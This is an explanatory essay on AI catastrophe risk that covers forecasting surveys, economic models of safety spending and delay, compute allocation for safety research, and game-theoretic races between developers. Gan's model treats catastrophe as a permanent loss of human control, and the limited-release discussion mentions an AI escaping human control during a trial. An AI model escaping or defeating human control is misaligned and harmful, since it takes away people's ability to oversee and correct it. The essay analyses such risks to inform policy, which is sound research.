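In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other fields. Participants made forecasts, argued with one another and could revise their forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute asked separately about extinction and about "catastrophe", meaning the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within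 a five-year period.

The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13 per cent. For extinction, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Quoting either group's catastrophe figure as its estimate of extinction therefore overstates that estimate four- to sixfold.

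The institute repeated the catastrophe question in May and June 2026, this time with the LEAP panel. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg column, gives the overall medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers for slow and rapid AI progress.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
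| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts gave more than five times the superforecasters' figure for 2100 in the tournament, and about twice their figure in 2026. The two panels had different members, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Forecasters said that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but the rapid scenario also describes far more capable AI, able to match or surpass the best humans. The difference between the last two rows therefore doesn't show what a developer would achieve by waiting a few months.

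Superforecasters don't rate every AI risk lower than experts do. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70 per cent, and the median expert put it at 62 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters, despite their track record, did no better overall than the experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to AI advances that then happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' low risk estimates, though someone who misjudges how fast AI improves can still be right about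 whether it kills people.

No one knows whether forecasters who are accurate over three years are also accurate over eighty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that the tournament should let researchers measure this over the coming decades. Scoring hardly helps to identify who is better at forecasting catastrophe itself. If none occurs by 2030, a forecaster who put the risk at 0.3 per cent will score almost the same as one who put it at 0.1 per cent, because they gave the safe outcome probabilities of 99.7 and 99.9 per cent.

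Debate hasn't settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people. The concerned group, all experts, put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups worked together to find questions whose answers, known by 2030, would most change their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He added in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

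### Which estimates justify spending

In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is low enough. Turning his condition round gives the lowest ten-year risk at which any spending is worthwhile. At his baseline values it is

δ₀ = 1 / (α × φ × βV) = 1 / (6.93 × 0.5 × 120) = 0.24%

Jones's simplified version replaces 6.93 with 5, which raises the threshold to 0.33 per cent. Correcting the error in his units raises the exact threshold to 2.4 per cent.

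Most forecasters give a figure for 2100, so their estimates need converting. If the risk is the same every year, a probability P over N years becomes

1 − (1 − P)^(10/N)

over ten years. The LEAP experts' 5 per cent covers about 74 years, which makes it 0.69 per cent a decade. AI Impacts sets no deadline in its main question, so the table treats the answer as a risk over 100 years. That is a guess, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a mean of 14.4 per cent from a 2023 survey of AI researchers that did set a 100-year deadline, not far from the 16.2 per cent that researchers gave without one.

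| Who | Stated estimate | Per decade | Above 0.24% (Jones's formula)? | Above 2.4% (units corrected)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the collaboration | 0.12% by 2100 | 0.016% | No | No |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | No | No |
| LEAP superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.4% by 2100 | 0.33% | Yes | No |
| Tournament experts, extinction | 3% by 2100 | 0.39% | Yes | No |
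| LEAP experts, catastrophe | 5% by 2100 | 0.69% | Yes | No |
| AI researchers, median | 10%, no deadline | 1.0% | Yes | No |
| LEAP experts, catastrophe, rapid progress | 10% by 2100 | 1.4% | Yes | No |
| Concerned experts in the collaboration | 20% by 2100 | 2.9% | Yes | Yes |

Most of these estimates justify spending under Jones's formula, but only the concerned experts' estimate does under the corrected formula. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate would also justify spending under the corrected formula.

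The "yes" answers for catastrophe are weaker than they look. Jones's δ₀ is the chance that AI kills the person who is paying, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the minimum to count as one, would leave most people alive. With that death toll, the LEAP experts' 0.69 per cent implies a personal risk of only 0.07 per cent, and the superforecasters' estimate implies 0.03 per cent. The experts' estimate for rapid progress implies 0.14 per cent, so none of the three reaches the lower threshold. The AI researchers' 10 per cent has a similar problem, because it includes futures in which people lose control but stay alive, and the value of a statistical life only measures the risk of death.

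Spreading the risk evenly over the years is also a strong assumption. Interpolating between LEAP's forecasts for 2030 and 2050 instead gives about 0.8 per cent for the experts and 0.3 per cent for the superforecasters over the next ten years, close to the figures in the table. AI researchers may expect the danger later. Their median date for machines that outdo humans at every task is 2042, and in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* the median respondent gave only a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years after such machines arrive. If most of the 10 per cent falls after the 2030s, 1 per cent is too high for the coming decade.

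A government that doesn't know whom to believe should average the estimates, weighting each by its credibility, rather than choosing one, because the expected benefit of safety spending rises in proportion to the probability of disaster. High estimates pull this average up. Giving the concerned experts an 8 per cent chance of being right, and the sceptics 92 per cent, already produces an average of 0.24 per cent. To reach 2.4 per cent, the government would have to give the concerned experts about an 84 per cent chance.

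Even if experts agreed on the risk, the answer would remain open, because the threshold also depends on how effectively spending reduces that risk, which the surveys do not cover. If all the risk were removable, and spending a year's GDP removed 99 per cent of it, the corrected threshold would fall to about 0.18 per cent. If only a tenth of the risk were removable, and spending a year's GDP removed a tenth of that, the threshold would rise to 79 per cent. Both cases lie within the ranges in Jones's simulations. On the square-root curve, some spending is worthwhile at any risk above zero.

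Growiec and Prettner only appear to avoid the problem. They calculate that a planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to eliminate a risk of even 1 per cent, which they describe as consistent with LeCun's low estimates. But complete safety is not available, and LeCun's figure in *The AI Risk Spectrum* is below 0.01 per cent, less than a hundredth of theirs. At LeCun's figure, safety spending fails Jones's condition in either form.

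### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a large enough loss by even a minute probability gives a large number, so expected value seems to justify spending on almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fortune. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the offer until even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. Critics of AI safety spending suspect that the case for it uses the same reasoning, with extinction as the loss so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify the expense.

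The standard reply is that the probabilities in the AI case aren't minute. Jones's 1 per cent is higher than the mortality rate of Covid-19, which people gave up a great deal to avoid. Insider.gr cites Molly Kinder, who researches AI and the labour market, as saying that people regularly go to great lengths to avoid risks much less likely and less harmful than an AI catastrophe by 2030, which the superforecasters put at 1 in 1,000. For example, the United States spends money on defence against asteroid impacts, a much less likely disaster.

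Jones's model also resists Pascal's mugging because its stakes are limited. It counts only people now alive, and 340 million Americans at $10 million each come to $3.4 quadrillion. Someone arguing for more spending therefore can't make up for a tiny probability by claiming ever larger stakes. The benefit of spending falls with the risk, and even on Jones's generous formula the best amount to spend is zero once the risk is below 0.24 per cent.

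This reply works well for estimates near 1 per cent if those estimates are meaningful. People who set ordinary safety policy can usually count past deaths, but nobody can do that for AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists difficulty with estimating rare or unprecedented events among the reasons people may prepare badly for extinction. A respondent who thinks the risk is very small may write down 1 per cent because it is the smallest number that comes to mind. The 2026 LEAP figures are more persuasive than most because superforecasters, who are used to working with small probabilities, still gave 2.4 per cent by 2100.

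The reply is weaker for a single programme, because one programme would remove only part of the risk. At Jones's values, a $1 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the risk to Americans by about 1 in 3.4 million. An effect that small can justify the spending if there is evidence for it. A crash barrier on one bend changes a driver's chance of dying by very little, but engineers can estimate the effect by comparing crashes on similar bends with and without barriers. If a safety programme has no comparable evidence, a 1 per cent risk of disaster doesn't show that the programme lowers that risk at all.

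The reply fails altogether for someone who accepts the sceptics' estimate of 0.016 per cent a decade and justifies the spending by counting future generations. If a trillion future people are included at $10 million each, the same $1 billion programme breaks even if it reduces the probability of disaster by 1 in 10 billion. Doubling the number of future people halves the reduction needed, just as the mugger got the wallet by promising a reward large enough to offset its low probability.

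## Models of what delay costs

A safety programme that lowers the risk of disaster can still fail a cost-benefit test if it delays a technology that would save lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which a sufficiently advanced AI might prevent. If it prevented only one in a thousand, a month's delay would mean about 5,100 more deaths. At the American value of a statistical life, that is a loss of $51 billion, far more than the $9 billion of delay that the imaginary safety programme could justify.

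The $51 billion is the cost of delaying AI everywhere, and one late AI release costs society much less. Most economic models of delay overstate the cost of a single late release because they treat AI as one technology that society adopts or postpones.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The *American Economic Review: Insights* published the article in 2024. In its first model, AI makes consumption grow by g = 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it brings a probability δ of extinction. Society should keep using the AI until

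v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts v(c) at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a person. If δ is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, so the AI is worth using until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If δ is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, and the AI is already too dangerous to use at all.

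The time v(c) takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, a rate Jones calls γ here and θ in his later paper. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and consumption has to rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, satisfaction approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Consumption then has to rise by only 57 per cent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

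His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, satisfaction is 7 − 1/c. Jones discounts the future by 2 per cent a year, half of it for mortality, so total welfare is

without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

with AI and 10 per cent growth: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7

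Adopting the AI is better than never having it if the risk is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent. Unlimited consumption from the first day would raise welfare to only 350 and the acceptable risk to only 7.1 per cent.

### Longer lives

The acceptable risk jumps if AI also helps people live longer. Suppose it halves annual mortality to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The discount rate falls to 1.5 per cent, welfare rises to

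7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458

and the acceptable risk becomes 29 per cent. Extra consumption is worth less and less to people who are already rich, but extra years of life keep their value. Extinction also takes away years of life, so medical progress offsets it directly in a way that higher incomes can't.

Caring more about the future can then make the gamble look better. Jones considers a society in which the same number of people are born each year but live for 200 years instead of 100. A planner who gives all future lives equal weight would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction to achieve that longer lifespan. Many people would reject that conclusion because they think it is worse for everyone to die at once than for the same number to die separately. Jones notes that this view could lower the acceptable risk.

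More importantly for safety spending, the 29 per cent figure compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Jones does not consider adopting it later, once safety work has reduced the risk. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 reported that pausing for some time was best in certain cases.

Jones's equations also show how much a year's delay must lower the risk to be worthwhile. If the initial risk is 1 per cent and AI affects only growth, the delay must lower it by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If AI also halves mortality, the threshold rises to about 0.6 points, more than half of the total risk. On these assumptions, a long delay for safety is hard to justify when the risk is already small.

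### Waiting for surgery

Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about existential risk since 2002, reaches a conclusion more favourable to speed. He objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, and prefers the example of a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient, but so will the disease. Bostrom counts only people already alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if

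(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any probability of universal death, p, below 97 per cent.

That is a very weak test, because a gamble can raise average life expectancy even if almost nobody would take it. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Like Jones's cutoff, his 97 per cent comes from comparing launching now with never launching.

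His next model allows for waiting. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after it. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as p falls each year by more than

m₀(1 − p) − m₁

The first term covers people who die during the delay but would otherwise have lived to benefit from the new medicine. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, a year's delay therefore has to lower it by about 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

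This exaggerates the cost of a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's population. People have 40 years left on average, but most are young enough that they are unlikely to die in any given year. Using the actual death rate lowers the required reduction to about 0.6 points.

| | Needed from a year's delay, if the risk is 1% | Needed, if the risk is 10% |
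|---|---|---|
| Jones, AI raises growth only | 0.2 points | AI not worth adopting |
| Jones, AI also halves mortality | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Bostrom, 2.5% die each year | More than the whole risk | 2.2 points |
| Bostrom, actual death rate | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |

The share of the risk that safety work must remove to justify a delay depends heavily on the initial risk. If that risk is 1 per cent, a year of safety work has to remove more than half of it in every row where AI extends life. If it is 10 per cent and the actual death rate applies, removing about a sixteenth is enough. A month's delay would then need to lower the risk by only about 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000.

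Other assumptions can make the best launch date earlier or later. It is later if people discount distant years of life or value each extra century less than the one before. It is usually earlier if life after superintelligence is better as well as longer. Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch, because waiting adds little safety, and so does very fast progress, because a short wait is enough.

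Bostrom also distinguishes between slowing development and pausing once a system is ready. He expects safety research to speed up when researchers can study the actual system, with the largest gains in the first weeks or months and further rapid progress for about a year. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. So even though his model treats delay as very harmful, it supports safety work when a developer has a finished product to sell.

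Another version adds safety tests. The decision-maker starts out not knowing which of seven levels, from 1 to 99 per cent, the system's risk is, and launches sooner if the system keeps passing. The tests shorten the wait in some scenarios and lower the risk at launch in others. A fixed delay is worse than using the test results, because it keeps safe systems waiting and may release dangerous ones.

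Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. That label fits the 97 per cent calculation better than it fits the models that recommend a pause. A more damaging limitation is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. He warns in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full judgement must consider factors he omits. His 2003 work found that, if future people count, very long delays can be best when they reduce existential risk. His timing results also obscure a conflict among people now alive, since the old and the sick lose more by waiting than the young and healthy.

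### When standing still is dangerous

Delay could also increase the risk of catastrophe it is meant to reduce. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why faster technological progress can make humanity safer overall. It shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer sooner, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

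State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous technology exists, whereas transition risk comes from developing the next one. Nuclear weapons, for example, create a state risk every year that countries keep them. If a dangerous period lasts 50 years and carries a 0.1 per cent risk each year, the total risk is about 5 per cent. Getting through the period in 25 years would cut that to about 2.5 per cent. If the risk comes only from developing new technologies, and each development is equally risky at any speed, going faster does not change the total.

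Haste may make each step more dangerous, though. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk. Suppose that at today's speed, state risk adds 5 points and transition risk adds 2. If transition risk grows in proportion to speed, s, the total is

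5/s + 2s

which is lowest at about 1.6 times today's speed. Below that speed, slowing down costs both safety and growth. If the two numbers were reversed, the safest speed would be about 0.6 times today's. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest rate of progress is typically above zero and may well be high.

This conclusion concerns technology as a whole, including protective inventions such as vaccines and detection systems. It doesn't support speeding up AI capability while safety research stays at the same pace. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a related distinction between slowing science and directing effort towards goals other than accelerating it.

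The second reason for going faster also depends on safety spending. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, growth can raise the annual risk at first, but a society that gets rich sooner shifts heavily towards safety and faces fewer dangerous years. If competition or bad policy prevents that shift, growth doesn't bring the protection that justified it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that extreme enough policy failures can make acceleration more dangerous.

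### Learning before use and learning from use

Waiting is more valuable if a mistake would be permanent. According to Jones, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are partly irreversible. Gan writes that in their model, society learns about the risks over time and adopts the technology gradually. Joshua Gans studies learning that comes from adoption itself, which generally favours faster adoption.

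An example with invented numbers shows why they differ. An AI system would bring $10 billion a year in benefits for ten years, but has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. The harm would cost $300 billion if it were permanent, but $30 billion if people could stop it by withdrawing the system after a year.

| | Expected value of releasing now | Expected value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is permanent, and a year's research would reveal it | $70 billion | $81 billion |
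| Harm stops when people withdraw the system | $88 billion | $81 billion |
| Harm is permanent, and only use would reveal it | $70 billion | $60 billion |

In the first row, waiting is better than releasing now, even though the $100 billion of benefits from releasing now exceeds the $30 billion of expected harm. Waiting gives up one year's benefits but allows a harmful release to be cancelled. In the last row, waiting gives up the same benefits, and no one learns anything from it.

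A limited release can combine the two kinds of learning. Suppose that in the last case the developer first gives the system to 5 per cent of users, and that a year of their experience reveals whether it is harmful. If both benefits and harm are 5 per cent as large during the trial, the expected value is about $80 billion, close to what research alone could achieve in the first case. A limited release works for harm that grows with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but much less well for an AI that could escape human control during the trial. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) considers a firm that learns both by waiting and by doing and, according to Gan, derives a speed limit that adapts as the firm learns.

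### Safety paid for by customers

A developer can also do more safety research without slowing its capability research by giving customers less compute. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this choice for a single lab. The lab puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takeoff lasts 18 months, with the lab's compute doubling every six months. In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control.

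If developers take the compute for safety work from customers, every new capability arrives on time but customers get less service. If they take it from capability research, new models arrive later. Safety researchers then have longer to prepare for each one, but the world is exposed to existing models for longer and customers wait longer for better ones.

Gan assumes that the value of customer services grows with the square root of compute. Cutting the customers' share from 45 to 35.2 per cent therefore costs them

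1 − √(35.2 / 45) ≈ 11.5 per cent

of the value they would have received during the takeoff period. Safety research gets the difference, which raises its share from 5 to 14.8 per cent. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent.

Better timing lowers the probability to 51 per cent for the same loss of services. The lab starts by putting more than a third of its compute into safety research, and returns to 5 per cent by the time capability is halfway to the endpoint. Early safety work takes less service away from customers because the lab has less compute to serve them with at that stage, and what researchers learn protects every later model. If the initial probability is 25 per cent, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent.

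The sacrifice equals about two months of average service during the takeoff period. Over five years it is less than 0.4 per cent of services, because compute grows so quickly that most of the total is provided in the later years. Allowing the lab to slow capability research as well would lower the 51 per cent by less than one percentage point. In this scenario, the lab can therefore get most of the available safety without delaying capability. The developer would still bear a cost, because its revenue comes from the customers it would be serving less.

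These probabilities are scenario inputs and results, not estimates. The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that proposes rules for pacing AI development. Gan chose the lower figure of 25 per cent and the 50/5/45 split. He also set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, which assumes that safety research works well.

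### Who should give up the compute

Taking one percentage point of compute from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about 0.11 months. Because of the extra time, using that compute for safety research reduces danger by 25 per cent more than using the same amount of compute taken from customers. Whether customers also lose less this way depends on how much better off they will be when the takeoff period ends and capability research no longer needs its compute.

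Let i be the customers' share before the end and j their share afterwards. Finishing raises the value of their services by

√(j / i) − 1

and capability research is the cheaper source if this gain is below 34 per cent. With i at 35.2 per cent, that means j below 63.5 per cent. If customers can use all the compute that capability research releases, their share rises to 95 per cent and the gain is 64 per cent. Delay is then expensive, and customers should pay for the extra safety work. If they can't use any of it, their share returns to 45 per cent and the gain is only 13 per cent, so capability research should pay.

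The answer is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If capability research initially uses more than 64 per cent of the lab's compute, cutting it causes so little delay that the cut should be worthwhile in either case, and Gan thinks Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest this is so. Cutting capability research should also be worthwhile in either case if society is willing to give up more than about 30 per cent of customer services, since customers place a higher value on the services lost in each further reduction. The model has only one lab and represents rivals by a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

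### What the extra time buys

In a companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a pause reduces danger. Let A be the danger still ahead, m the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w the danger of keeping the current model in use for another month. If development resumes afterwards along the same path, the value of a short pause is, per month,

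mA − w

The total danger, A, is 1.386 at the start of the takeoff period, which corresponds to a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Each month of pause removes 8.6 per cent of the remaining danger (m = 0.086) and adds 0.0024 (w), so A falls by about 0.117 in the first month. After a year of pause, A is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 per cent probability.

If safety researchers learn nothing, m is zero, and a year's pause raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 75.7 per cent while customers wait a year longer for better models. Early in the takeoff period, however, with the same danger ahead, a pause would reduce risk even if research were only one fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes. That reduction may not justify making customers wait.

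Late pauses are harder to defend. In Gan's analysis, with safety research at its usual 5 per cent of compute, another month of waiting adds danger from about month 16 of the 18. By then the current model is dangerous to keep in use, and there is little future danger left for new knowledge to prevent. Bostrom, by contrast, recommends pausing after the system is built but before it is deployed. The conclusions differ partly because Gan's current model stays in use during the pause. Bostrom also expects researchers to learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors, while Gan's baseline assumes a constant rate of learning and no loss of earlier knowledge.

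Gan tests the alternative for a year-long pause in which the compute from capability research goes to safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to begin the pause moves from the start to about month 9. Pausing at that point lowers the risk from 75 to 27 per cent, while pausing immediately lowers it to 30 per cent. In the baseline, an immediate pause lowers it to 15 per cent.

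Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, which makes it risky to promise both safety and speed. Gan considers a regulator that wants to cap each of three companies' monthly risk at about 1.6 per cent and delay AI by no more than a year. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no allocation of compute can meet both limits.

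## Models of competition between developers

Gan's model has only one lab, but real developers have rivals, and a developer that slows down for safety may lose the market to one that doesn't. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how developers can all end up rushing even when they would all prefer a careful race.

### Two developers and one prize

Two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast developer beats a careful one 90 per cent of the time. The winner's system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the winner was careful and a 10 per cent chance if it was fast. A disaster destroys the prize, and each developer also loses 100, whoever caused it.

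If both developers are careful, each has a 49 per cent chance of winning the prize of 100 without a disaster and a 2 per cent chance of losing 100, so each expects 49 − 2 = 47. If only one is fast, it has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent chance of winning without a disaster. The chance of disaster rises to 9.2 per cent, so the fast developer expects 81 − 9.2 = 71.8 and its careful rival expects 9.8 − 9.2 = 0.6.

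| A developer's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 47 | 0.6 |
| Fast | 71.8 | 35 |

Each developer does better by going fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore go fast, and each expects a payoff of 35, although each could expect 47 if both were careful. Jones sees this prisoner's dilemma in the race between AI companies.

Most of what a developer gains by rushing comes from its rival. Going fast against a careful rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent, which transfers 39.2 from the rival. The extra danger lowers the fast developer's payoff by 14.4 and the rival's by 7.2. So the fast developer gains 24.8, but the two together lose 21.6. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the pressure to race into impatience, danger to others and the contest for the prize.

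### When a disaster costs more

A larger loss from disaster should make developers more careful, and up to a point it does. If L is the loss to each developer, care is the better reply to a careful rival when

49 − 0.02L > 81 − 0.092L, or L > 444

but haste remains the better reply to a fast rival as long as

45 − 0.1L > 9.8 − 0.092L, or L < 4,400

Between 444 and 4,400, mutual caution and mutual haste are both stable, because neither developer gains by changing course alone. Mutual haste persists because, when one developer slows down alone, the fast rival wins nine times in ten and the probability of disaster falls only from 10 to 9.2 per cent.

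Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each developer now wants to be careful if the other will be, so the problem is whether they trust each other. The last column below shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will be careful before care is the better choice.

| Loss to each developer | Payoff if both are careful | Payoff if both are fast | Confidence needed |
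|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 35 | Care never pays |
| 500 | 39 | −5 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 29 | −55 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 9 | −155 | 15% |
| 5,000 | −51 | −455 | Care always pays |

Legal liability could raise L, but only up to what the developer has to lose, and 444 is more than four times the prize.

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the real race is already a stag hunt. Its author compares building superintelligence with not building it at all. If W is the value of winning, D the size of the loss from doom and p the probability that the winner's system causes doom, mutual restraint is stable when

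p > W / (W + D)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent risk of doom is enough to offset the expected benefit of winning, and the threshold falls to 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad. A commenter objected that a lab's leader may see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. Such a person might value winning as much as they fear doom, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent.

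The post adds that, strictly speaking, a treaty in a stag hunt needs no enforcement once each side is sure that the other will comply. This condition is demanding, since even an 85 per cent chance that the rival will be careful isn't enough in the two-developer example with a loss of 500.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026), a finance researcher, argues that a larger shared loss deters no one. Tan models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts winner and loser equally. Because the catastrophe lowers both payoffs by the same amount, it cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting the rival do so. Players then deploy even when they expect a net loss, and a more severe catastrophe widens the range of conditions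 in which this happens, which Tan calls the "suicide region". Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not deter players, since the winner would still take all.

The same cancellation occurs if the example is changed so that a fast developer always beats a careful one, because slowing down alone then leaves the probability of disaster at 10 per cent. Against a fast rival, the expected payoff is 45 − 0.1L for rushing and −0.1L for taking care, so L cancels out and rushing is better by 45. But mutual caution is still stable once L exceeds about 513, so the cancellation applies to a developer who is sure that the rival will go ahead regardless.

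Tan largely accepts this. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, restraint becomes stable once the cost of misalignment risk exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's players are already racing and assume the rival will accelerate. They disagree about whether a rival would respond to restraint, which can't be settled with algebra. Tan's premise that second place is worth almost nothing doesn't fit today's market, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell frontier models. It could hold for a future system that let its owner dominate every field.

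### What developers know about each other

Most later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

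Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses half of full safety and the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent.

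Teams that know their own capability take more risks when they are weak. If all capabilities are public, only the leader's safety matters, and the leader gives up as much of it as it must to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, so at full enmity a lead of 0.3 means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
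|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row of the table, which is why Armstrong and colleagues call information a hazard. But companies know a good deal about their own models, so total ignorance isn't a practical policy. The practical choice is between keeping capabilities private and publishing them, and the table shows that either can be safer.

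The case for secrecy also rests on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study states competing for a military technology and allow for luck. If k is a state's performance after paying for safety, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × (k₁ − k₂)))

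where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, and 99.3 per cent if m is 50. Publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when m is high, a limit on the earlier result that *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the work, spells out. At lower values, states that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the corner-cutting by states that discover they are close.

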